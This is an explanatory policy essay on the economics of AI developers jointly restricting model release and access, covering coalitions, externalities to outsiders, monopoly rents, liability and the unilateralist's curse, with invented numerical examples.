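# When AI developers jointly restrict release and access: who gains and who pays

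## What AI developers have restricted together, and who else is affected

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes restrict their work or its release, usually for safety. They keep a model on their own servers, open it only to chosen users, keep a discovery secret, or slow their work down. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its network but can also help a criminal break into it. A developer that restricts its work alone may lose business to a rival that does not, so the leading companies have looked for ways to do so together.

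These decisions affect many people and organisations that had no part in making them, including the hospital. Economists call such an effect an external cost or an external benefit. A developer internalises the effect if it counts it as its own when deciding. A coalition is a group of developers that has agreed on a restriction, and non-members are the developers outside it. Third parties, or outsiders, are all the people and organisations affected by the agreement that had no part in it, including non-members.

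### What a developer can hold back

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes the file has released open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can instead keep the file and sell hosted access, where users send requests to the developer's servers and receive only the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most advanced models only through hosted access, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

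Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Each download is a complete working copy that the developer cannot switch off, monitor or replace with a safer version. For this reason, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which compares release policies mathematically, assigns open release a one-time penalty that hosted access does not carry in the baseline case. The developer also loses most of its safeguards. On its own servers, it can run classifiers (programs that screen requests for signs of misuse), close abusive accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with downloaded copies. Those copies keep the model's training to refuse certain requests, though a user can undo it with a small amount of further training. Commey still gives the refusals some value because they can deter casual misusers who would not bother to remove them.

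A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but publishing is irreversible. Commey allows that hosted access can also lead to sudden losses, for example from a break-in at the provider or a failure that hits every customer at once. A hosted model's capabilities can also leak more slowly through distillation, in which a rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that this can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures. A distilled copy is one example of a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability. Stolen weights or a competitor's product can also be substitutes.

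Developers can also create a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before its wider release so they have time to find and repair weaknesses. Developers can sell a model to everyone but block one capability, such as help with breaking encryption. They can also keep research findings secret, which matters when a finding itself explains how to carry out an attack.

The pace of development is the last thing to restrict, and the hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down. Amodei wanted the leading developers to coordinate, with government help, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The most ambitious version of his proposal was an international "speed limit" on models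 that build improved versions of themselves. Any of these companies could slow down on its own, but according to ABC News, competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump stop them.

### Who stands outside the agreement

Customers feel a restriction first, because they lose a product or never get it. In June 2026, a government order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. One American dispute since then concerns a customer whose staff in Canada had used one of those models. A restriction can also benefit customers by preventing an attack on their own systems, but unlike the loss of a product, that benefit is invisible.

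Excluded defenders are organisations that must protect computer systems but are not given early access. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) singles out small and poorly resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because they were not worth the effort, but automation removes that protection. These operators lose if attackers get a powerful model, or a substitute, while the operators have nothing comparable. They gain if defenders with access repair software that the operators also use.

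Researchers who have an open model's weights on their own machines can audit the model, adapt it and keep their questions private. A provider of hosted access may see those questions, and its prices or eligibility rules may exclude some researchers. A few researchers could get more access than publication of the weights would give them. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Other researchers would have to rely on what those evaluators can report.

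A coalition can help or hurt developers outside it. They can gain the customers it turns away. But the coalition may also share warnings only among its members, or write safety standards that suit large companies and then become a requirement for entering the market.

Misuse also harms people, many of whom never use an AI model. They include patients of a hospital that criminals have locked out of its records, and households whose water company has lost control of its pumps. Meserole described relatively unsophisticated criminals who already use AI to help them make and sell ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Potential victims have the most to gain from a delay that works, but they are scattered and mostly unaware of the decision, so they are badly placed to bargain over it. The groups also overlap. A hospital can be a customer, an excluded defender and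 a victim, with a different interest in each role.

### Agreed, parallel and government-made restraint

Joint restrictions can look alike from outside but arise in three ways. Developers may agree on a restriction, they may separately adopt similar ones (parallel restraint), or a government may order or broker one. The difference matters because companies can break an agreement, but under parallel restraint they have made no promise to break, and a government order binds them whether or not they consent.

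| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | One developer alone; forerunner of parallel restraint |
| July 2023 | Four developers found the Frontier Model Forum | Agreed, but restricts nothing |
| March 2025 | Forum members sign an information-sharing agreement | Agreed |
| April 2026 | News emerges that three members share information on distillation | Agreed |
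| April 2026 | Anthropic limits a cyber-capable model to chosen firms; OpenAI reportedly plans the same | Parallel |
| June 2026 | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Government-ordered |
| September 2026 | AI executives sign an accord at the White House | Government-brokered |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announce limits on cryptography findings | Agreed, in consultation with government |

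**Agreed restraint** has one standing institution, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023 in a joint text, published as Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) and Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. The founders gave it four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge about risks with governments, academics and others, and supporting uses such as early cancer detection. Withholding models was not one of them. Membership was open to organisations that build and deploy "frontier" models, roughly those at or beyond the existing state of the art, and that show a strong commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six members, which do not include SpaceXAI or any start-up.

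The Forum's main practical achievement is a channel for members to warn each other. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members, as the Forum explained in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026 members had used the channel to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

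On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) added that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, which protects their commercial lead as well as the public. The extent of this cooperation is less clear than the headline suggests. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has testified that competition law made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security, which quotes that testimony, goes further, stating that American companies are not collaborating to stop the practice. Both accounts could be true if the companies compare signs of copying and then each respond alone. In that case, they would have agreed to share information but not to jointly limit anyone's access.

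The cryptography case of 5 December 2026 comes closer to joint withholding. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were not publishing their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. This was not purely an agreement between rivals, because the companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and because the statement contains no promise by either company to the other.

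**Parallel restraint** has a longer history, usually traced to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, from the smaller versions to the largest. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument, since OpenAI meant to publish the model and chose to do so slowly. One company's staged release is not strictly parallel restraint, but it is the precedent for developers who set their own limits without a pact.

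The clear modern case came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, to selected technology and security firms and ruled out a public release until it had adequate safeguards for models of that class. Within days, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a cyber-capable model for a similarly small group, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. The word "following" in that title is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Two companies that face the same danger, and the same embarrassment if something goes wrong, can adopt the same policy without communicating, so similar policies alone are weak evidence of a deal.

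**Government-made restraint** came abruptly on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The export controls lasted 18 days. The customer with staff in Canada sued over them, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI first released its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, a softer intervention that is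 easy to mistake for the company's own choice.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was milder still, as none of its reported measures restricts access to a model. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It matters here because rival companies signed one text with a government and left open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

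### The agreement that is missing

Binding agreements among rival developers to withhold open weights are hard to find. The Forum's agreement covers information, and the cryptography statement covers findings and safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each already keep the weights of their most advanced models private, so a pact among those three would mostly formalize current practice. It would have a substantial effect only if it included companies that might otherwise publish their weights. Just Security discusses a related idea, in which American developers would jointly limit the first release of new models to trusted partners, but treats it as a hypothetical arrangement that competition law may forbid, not one already under way.

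The nearest thing to a new coalition is a planned standards body. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the body, which the three hoped to launch, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's Chinese-language summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its intended work as supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and accrediting auditors. The list does not include withholding weights. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though their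 models could come under the standards later if they grew capable enough. Some people in the industry already worried that the body would become a barrier to entry for open-model developers.

The likely effects of a pact on open weights therefore have to be inferred from related cases: a channel for warnings, a pair of similar product decisions, an 18-day order, and a secret that two companies are keeping. Each case raises the question of whose losses the developers considered when they chose the restriction, and whether they considered those of a water company that never hears of the model. Who is bound also matters, since a start-up outside the Forum or a laboratory in China has promised nothing. The last question is who benefits, and in particular whether safety gained by the companies and their chosen partners ever reaches people who had no part in the decision.

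## Which costs a group of developers counts, and which it leaves out

Developers decide whether to release a model by weighing gains against costs, and the answer depends on whose gains and costs they include. A lone developer that cares only about itself counts only its own. A coalition counts those of all its members. Economists compare both with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and costs. Real developers usually care about outsiders to some extent, but it is easier to start with developers that do not.

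### An invented example

In this invented example, there are four developers, and one is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Release would earn that developer $8 million and cost it $1 million. It would also cost each of the other three $3 million, because misuse of one company's model can damage trust in the whole industry and bring tighter rules for everyone.

A developer acting alone releases the model, because its gain of 8 is more than its own cost of 1. A coalition of two would count costs of 4 and still release, while the two non-members would lose 6 between them. A coalition of three would count costs of 7, which is still less than 8. Only a coalition of all four, which counts costs of 10, withholds the model. In general, if release earns a developer g, costs it c and costs every other developer d, a coalition of k members withholds when c + (k − 1)d is more than g. Each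 member would still gain by breaking the agreement and releasing alone, which puts the agreement at risk.

So far the calculation leaves out everyone outside the group of developers. Suppose release harms outsiders by H, for example through extra ransomware attacks, and benefits them by B. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the benefits of open weights into four kinds: research, outside scrutiny of models, wider adoption and innovation, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), small developers can also adapt an open model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without such access.

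Suppose release would harm outsiders by H and benefit them by B. If H is 40 and B is 25, withholding the model leaves outsiders 15 better off. The planner would also withhold, because release brings total gains of 33 (8 for the coalition and 25 for outsiders) and total costs of 50 (10 for the coalition and 40 for outsiders). If H is only 10 and B is still 25, withholding leaves outsiders 15 worse off, and the planner would release the model because the gains of 33 exceed the costs of 20. The coalition of four withholds in both cases because it counts only its own gain of 8 and cost of 10.

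This is a little unfair to the coalition, because the developers' own costs probably depend on H, the harm to outsiders. A less harmful release should cause less public anger. Suppose that when H falls from 40 to 10, the developers' costs also fall to a quarter, so that a release costs the developer responsible 0.25 and each of the others 0.75. The coalition then counts costs of only 2.5 and releases, as the planner would. A selfish coalition can therefore make the right choice if its own costs rise and fall with H.

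The benefits are a bigger problem because people rarely protest about losing a product they never had, so a coalition feels little pressure when it withholds something useful. If H is 40 and B is 60, the planner would release (68 against 50), but the coalition still withholds. The totals also combine gains and losses that fall on different outsiders. Patients who avoid a ransomware attack and researchers who lose a useful model are mostly different people, and nobody compensates the researchers.

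### When people can go elsewhere

The example assumes that withholding the model prevents all of its harms and all of its benefits. In reality, some people will find a substitute. Let s be the share of harmful use that substitutes replace, and t the share of beneficial use. Withholding then prevents only (1 − s)H of harm and gives up only (1 − t)B of benefit, so the net gain to outsiders is:

(1 − s)H − (1 − t)B

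Suppose again that H is 40 and B is 25, but that criminals can replace 80% of the harmful use (s = 0.8) while ordinary users can replace only 20% of the beneficial use (t = 0.2). Withholding prevents 8 of harm and gives up 20 of benefit, so outsiders lose 12. With the same B, s and t, outsiders would gain only if H were above 100.

| Case | H | B | s | t | Outsiders' gain from withholding | Four developers' gain | Total |
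|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large harm | 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 | +15 | +2 | +17 |
| Small harm | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | −15 | +2 | −13 |
| Large harm, criminals find substitutes more easily | 40 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −12 | +2 | −10 |

The table keeps the developers' own figures fixed, although a rival's model could cause some of the same public anger. The difference between s and t matters most. If both were 0.8, outsiders would still gain, but only 3 instead of 15. Substitutes turn a gain into a loss only when they replace more of the harmful use than of the beneficial use. Criminals may find substitutes more easily than a hospital, because they can use stolen or illegally copied models while the hospital has to stay within the law. But casual misusers may have fewer alternatives than a well-funded company, so beneficial use could also be easier to replace. Commey makes a similar comparison over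 time, asking which group finds a substitute sooner.

Dutch electricity companies ran into this problem in 2013, when they agreed to close five coal-fired power plants early. The Dutch competition authority expected higher prices to cost the public about €75 million a year and valued the lower emissions at only €30 million, according to *Compensatory Public Good Provision by a Private Cartel* (Schinkel and Tóth, 2019). The authority gave little credit for the carbon reductions because other companies in the European Union's emissions trading system could use the permits that the closed plants no longer needed, so s was close to 1 for carbon dioxide. The electricity companies could have fixed this by taking enough permits off the market, but they refused.

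Outsiders gain from an agreement if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it removes, after allowing for substitutes. An agreement that only formalised what the developers already do would leave outsiders no better or worse off.

### The money in scarcity

A restriction can also earn the developers money. If they agree not to publish weights but continue to sell hosted access, their customers have one fewer alternative and may have to pay more. If this extra revenue is R, the four developers' gain from withholding rises from 2 to 2 + R, and the outsiders' gain falls by R because they pay it. The outsiders now gain only if (1 − s)H is more than (1 − t)B + R.

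With H at 40, B at 25 and no substitutes, extra revenue (R) of 20 turns the outsiders' gain of 15 into a loss of 5. The total gain is still 17, because R only moves money from customers to developers. A restriction can therefore benefit society overall while harming people outside the agreement. Extra revenue also makes restrictions more likely. Without it, a coalition of three would release the model (8 against 7). If withholding earned the coalition more than 1 in extra revenue, it would withhold even a model that was harmless to outsiders.

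R could be large. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. Part of that difference may pay for convenience or reliability, so it doesn't measure R directly, but it suggests that closed developers have a lot to lose when a good open model appears. Björkegren also notes that the industry became more secretive around the time its models became commercially useful. This is consistent with both growing concern about safety and growing interest in profit.

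*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the capability gap between the best models and the best open-weight models fell by about half over the period it covers. In the paper's model, this roughly doubled the rate at which progress elsewhere erodes a closed developer's position. The paper estimates that users gained an amount equal to 18% or 49% of the industry's annual paid revenue, depending on how sensitive they are to price. A coalition that stopped open models from catching up would keep some of that value for its members.

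Openness is still not always the right choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares letting a developer choose how open to be with a law that requires full openness. In one illustrative example, the law raises welfare from about 60 to 194. However, the paper counts only company profits and consumer benefits as welfare. It leaves out harm from misuse, which amounts to assuming that H is zero. A coalition that talks only about safety makes the opposite mistake by ignoring the benefits, B.

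If R is large enough, members may also want the restriction for its own sake and do as little for the public as they can. Schinkel and Tóth studied cartels (competitors that agree to limit competition) that may raise prices if they also provide a public benefit. They found that a profit-seeking cartel would raise prices as far as it could and provide the smallest benefit the rules allowed. An AI coalition has no such rule to meet unless a government sets one, and benefits to outsiders do not always count in its favor under competition law.

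### Buchanan's argument about monopoly

The calculation above treats R as money that customers hand over. But when prices rise, some customers stop buying. They lose the product, and sellers don't receive the money they would have paid. The economist James Buchanan showed in 1969 that this loss can outweigh the benefit of limiting a harmful product.

Suppose each sale of a product costs the seller 4 and does 3 of harm to outsiders, so its full cost to society is 7. In a competitive market, the price falls to about 4. Customers who value the product at only 5 then buy it, even though that is less than its full cost, so limiting sales helps. But a monopolist might charge 10. A customer who values the product at 9 then goes without, even though serving that customer would leave society 2 better off. In that case sales are already too low, so limiting them further makes things worse.

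The result depends on how much harm each sale does. If the harm were 8, the full cost would be 12, and even a monopolist would sell to some people who valued the product at only 10 or 11, so limiting those sales would help. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* states that a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful product, while a market without full competition may produce too much or too little.

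Buchanan's argument also implies that a monopoly in something harmful can be better than competition, because a monopolist that sells less causes less harm. In *Defense of Organized Crime*, Buchanan (1972) applied this idea to crime and found some advantages in letting one organisation dominate it. A coalition that raises the price of a dangerous model could reduce harm in the same way, even if its members only wanted the money.

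Other economists doubted that monopoly would matter much in practice. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the benefits of taxing pollution would probably be far larger than any losses from weak competition. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, tested the two views on the American cement industry, which has few producers and high carbon emissions. They used 25 years of data to model how cement companies set their output, invest and close plants, then simulated several ways of making the companies pay for their emissions.

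Buchanan's concern was justified in a wide range of cases. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, the researchers' summary of the final study, reports that all four policies they tested make society worse off if a tonne of carbon does less than $40 of damage and companies pay the full cost of that damage. If the damage is $30 a tonne and companies must buy all their permits, the loss is $18 billion. Companies close plants, the remaining producers face less competition, and equally polluting imported cement replaces some of the lost output.

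Even with damage at $45 a tonne, the best carbon price was $5 in coastal markets and $15 inland. Adding a tax on imports raised the best coastal price to $25, because buyers could no longer avoid the charge as easily by switching to foreign cement. Similarly, the case for restricting AI should be stronger when it is harder for criminals to find a substitute.

Every tonne of cement from a given plant does about the same damage, while most uses of an AI model are harmless and a few could be disastrous. A developer that can identify dangerous users can restrict only them, preventing much of the harm while losing little of the benefit. Buchanan's argument applies most strongly to broad restrictions, such as a joint decision to keep a useful model off the market. It also applies more strongly to coalitions than to lone developers, because rivals that restrict supply together begin to act like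 a monopoly.

### Why a developer can be too closed or too open

So far, the developers have ignored outsiders completely. Commey allows for some concern by writing a laboratory's payoff as:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the laboratory's profit under a given release policy, and J is the total harm over time, with later harm counting for less. χ (chi) is the share of that harm that the laboratory counts as its own loss, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). J takes account of the protection that defenders gain from using the model, so a laboratory with a low χ gives too little weight to that protection as well as to the damage from misuse.

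In the invented example, the lone developer earns 7 after its own costs, so it releases unless χH, the share of the harm it counts, is more than 7. It therefore withholds the model if it counts more than 17.5% of the harm when H is 40, or more than 70% when H is 10. Counting more of the harm does not always lead to a better decision. Release is the better choice when H is 10, but a developer that counted all of the harm and none of the benefit would withhold the model.

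Commey sees reasons why a laboratory may be too open or too closed. It may be too closed because hosted access brings in subscriptions and data about users, keeps customers dependent on it, and gives it control over the products that others build. The laboratory gets these benefits even if the restriction does not improve security. Part of the harm falls on defenders who have to do without the model.

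A laboratory may instead be too open. Releasing weights for free can attract users and developers to its other products, make its technology a standard, and undercut a rival that charges for something similar. Much of the harm from misuse, however, falls on people outside the laboratory. Commey notes that Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. Some major developers also use legal terms or technical barriers that make it harder for outside researchers to test existing safeguards.

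These incentives depend on how a company makes its money. A company that sells hosted access gains from restriction, while one that sells something else may gain from giving its model away. A cloud provider can profit either way, because customers need its computers in both cases. A coalition whose members all sell hosted access is therefore likely to lean towards restriction, and the members will not correct each other because they share this bias. Commey does not estimate χ for any laboratory, so it is hard to say which mistake is more common.

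### What could make developers count more of the harm

Liability is the most direct way to raise χ. If victims can sue a developer for the harm its model causes, the developer has to include that harm in its plans. Commey blames weak liability for part of the gap between what is good for laboratories and what is good for everyone.

But a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose H is 40 because release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs outsiders 4,000. If the developer's assets and insurance together come to 500, it expects to pay only 5 (1% of 500), even if the courts hold it responsible for everything. Its total expected cost is then 6, less than the 8 it earns, so it releases. Liability therefore works worst for the rare disasters that worry people most. It also covers only the harm from releasing a model. A hospital might sue over an attack that a released model made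 possible, but it could hardly sue a developer for never releasing a model that would have prevented one.

Insurance can turn the risk of a future disaster into a premium that the developer pays now, which gives developers a reason to be careful if insurers charge careful companies less. But in August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that these exclusions were spreading through the policies businesses buy to cover injuries and professional mistakes. A business with such a policy may have to pay for an AI accident itself, and the victims may get nothing if it can't. The exclusions give the developer more reason to be careful only if its customers start to demand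 that it protect them against these losses.

Developers' own insurance is limited too. Anthropic warned in its filing for an initial public offering that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These make a developer count the losses of the people it has contracts with, but not those of outsiders, such as a household whose water supply fails. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also worries about the lost benefits and proposes government measures to build a working insurance market.

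Reputation can make a developer care about harm that no court would make it pay for. Its effect on a coalition depends on what customers do after an accident. In the invented example, they lose trust in every developer, so all four have a reason to prevent each other's mistakes. But customers might move to a safer rival. If each of the other three developers gained 1 from the accident instead of losing 3, the coalition would count gains of 11 against a cost of 1, and would have an even stronger reason to release than the lone developer had.

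An agreement can also weaken competition on responsibility. In *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Leonard Treuren describe a model in which customers will pay more for responsibly made products, so competing companies invest in responsibility to win them. If the companies agree on a common standard, they no longer have to outdo each other, so they choose a lower standard and save money, even when they care about responsibility for its own sake. An agreement to limit output instead makes them invest more, because winning each customer becomes more profitable, but it leaves consumers worse off.

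The model fits AI only in part, because it requires customers to know how responsible each company is, and few can judge the safety of an AI system. Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel, 2025) cites one study in which American companies became more socially responsible after lower import tariffs increased competition. It also cites research in which Norwegian doctors controlled access to public healthcare less strictly when they faced more competition for patients.

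Unlike liability, a mission or ownership structure could make a developer count benefits as well as harms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Humanity includes both the people harmed by a released model and the people who lose out when a company withholds one. But the mission includes no rule for weighing one group's interests against the other's, and Axios expected that it might make some investors value the company's shares less.

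*Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2022) shows that owners who care only about money may still commit their company to a wider mission, because the commitment changes how the company acts in ways that eventually benefit them. Outsiders can also gain from such a mission, but the owners have no financial reason to keep it once it stops being profitable.

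A laboratory experiment by Gomez Martinez and colleagues suggests that concern for outsiders may matter more than the chance to make an agreement. Volunteers played competing companies and chose whether to sell a "fair" product or an "unfair" one. Each sale of the unfair product harmed another volunteer who had no part in the deal. In some sessions, the two sellers could first negotiate over which product each would offer, but not over prices. This made no significant difference to the overall share of fair products sold. Pairs of sellers who cared little about others did sell more fair products when they could negotiate, because offering different products let them charge more. The volunteers did not have investors to answer to, so the same concern may count for less in a real company.

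## The case that joint restraint protects people outside the agreement

A developer that cares about outsiders can still fail to protect them, because their safety also depends on what its rivals do. Supporters of joint restraint argue that competition pushes even careful developers to hurry, and that one overconfident developer can undo the caution of all the others, sometimes permanently.

### A race that the runners would rather slow

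Suppose two developers can each work fast or slowly. If both work slowly, they have time to test their models and each earns 6. If both work fast, accidents and rushed products leave each with 3. If only one works fast, it takes most of the customers and earns 8, while the other earns 1. Working fast earns more whatever the rival does (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 1), so both work fast and each earn 3. Each would agree to work slowly if it could be sure the other would too.

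Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the leading AI companies. Some of the companies' staff describe the situation similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend.

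The numbers above are the developers' own earnings, so they explain only why developers might want a joint slowdown. Outsiders gain if the developers use the extra time to make their models safer, and if this benefits outsiders more than the delay harms them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers wanted to study, so nobody could have used the time well. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

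The same essay shows how delay can harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right about both the danger and the cures, a year's delay would protect many people, but some patients would die before a cure arrived.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

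Developers with no interest in money could still release too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but has to estimate this and may be wrong. If any of them can act alone, the decision falls to the person with the highest estimate, who is also the most likely to have overestimated. Winning bidders at auctions often overpay for a similar reason.

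Suppose that a model is too dangerous to publish and that five developers could each publish an equivalent one. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. In general, if N developers each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is:

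1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes by mistake would be 65%. But if five developers agree to follow a majority vote, three of them have to make the same mistake before anyone publishes, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

Voting can also keep a safe model from people who would benefit from it. In the table, each developer is also assumed to have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

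| Rule for publishing | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

A coalition that gives every member a veto therefore has the curse in reverse, because its most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. The argument for pooling judgments supports something like majority rule, and a pact that simply forbids publication doesn't pool judgments.

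A vote also binds only the developers that take part. If three of the five form a coalition and follow a majority vote while the other two decide alone, the chance that someone publishes the dangerous model is still 21%. The secret of the hydrogen bomb got out in a similar way. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny.

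Developers could reduce the problem without any agreement by being more cautious when others can also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious in one simple case, using a scale on which the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1. If only one person can act, that person should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above 0. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do this calculation in practice, so they also suggest an easier rule, that each person should act only if they think most of the others would vote for it. Developers could follow that rule through parallel restraint, without meeting.

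### What a vote cannot fix

Voting works this well only if the developers make different mistakes. Suppose all five use the same safety test, which has a 5% chance of missing the danger and misleading all of them, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, as before. The chance that a majority approves the dangerous model then rises from 0.9% to 5.8%, and adding more developers who use the same test could not bring it below 5%.

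A shared interest is worse than a shared test because voting can magnify the bias it creates. Suppose all five developers sell hosted access and would lose money if a good open model appeared. If this makes each of them 60% likely to judge a harmless open model too dangerous to release, a majority will reach that conclusion 68% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect voting to reduce bias only when the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

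Another question is who should have a vote. If two of three developers favour a release that will affect millions of people, and almost all of those people oppose it, it seems wrong to count only the developers. The developers may also be unusually optimistic, since anyone who thought the technology too dangerous had a reason not to develop it. For the same reason, some worried people leave companies that would have a vote. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

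Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a say in the decision, noting only that the people able to act are usually easy to identify. The question matters a great deal to outsiders, because a vote among developers corrects mistakes about how much harm a release would do but gives the developers no new reason to care about that harm.

Another objection is that people who ignored a consensus have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting independently in this way usually helps society. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. They add that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much respect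 for authority.

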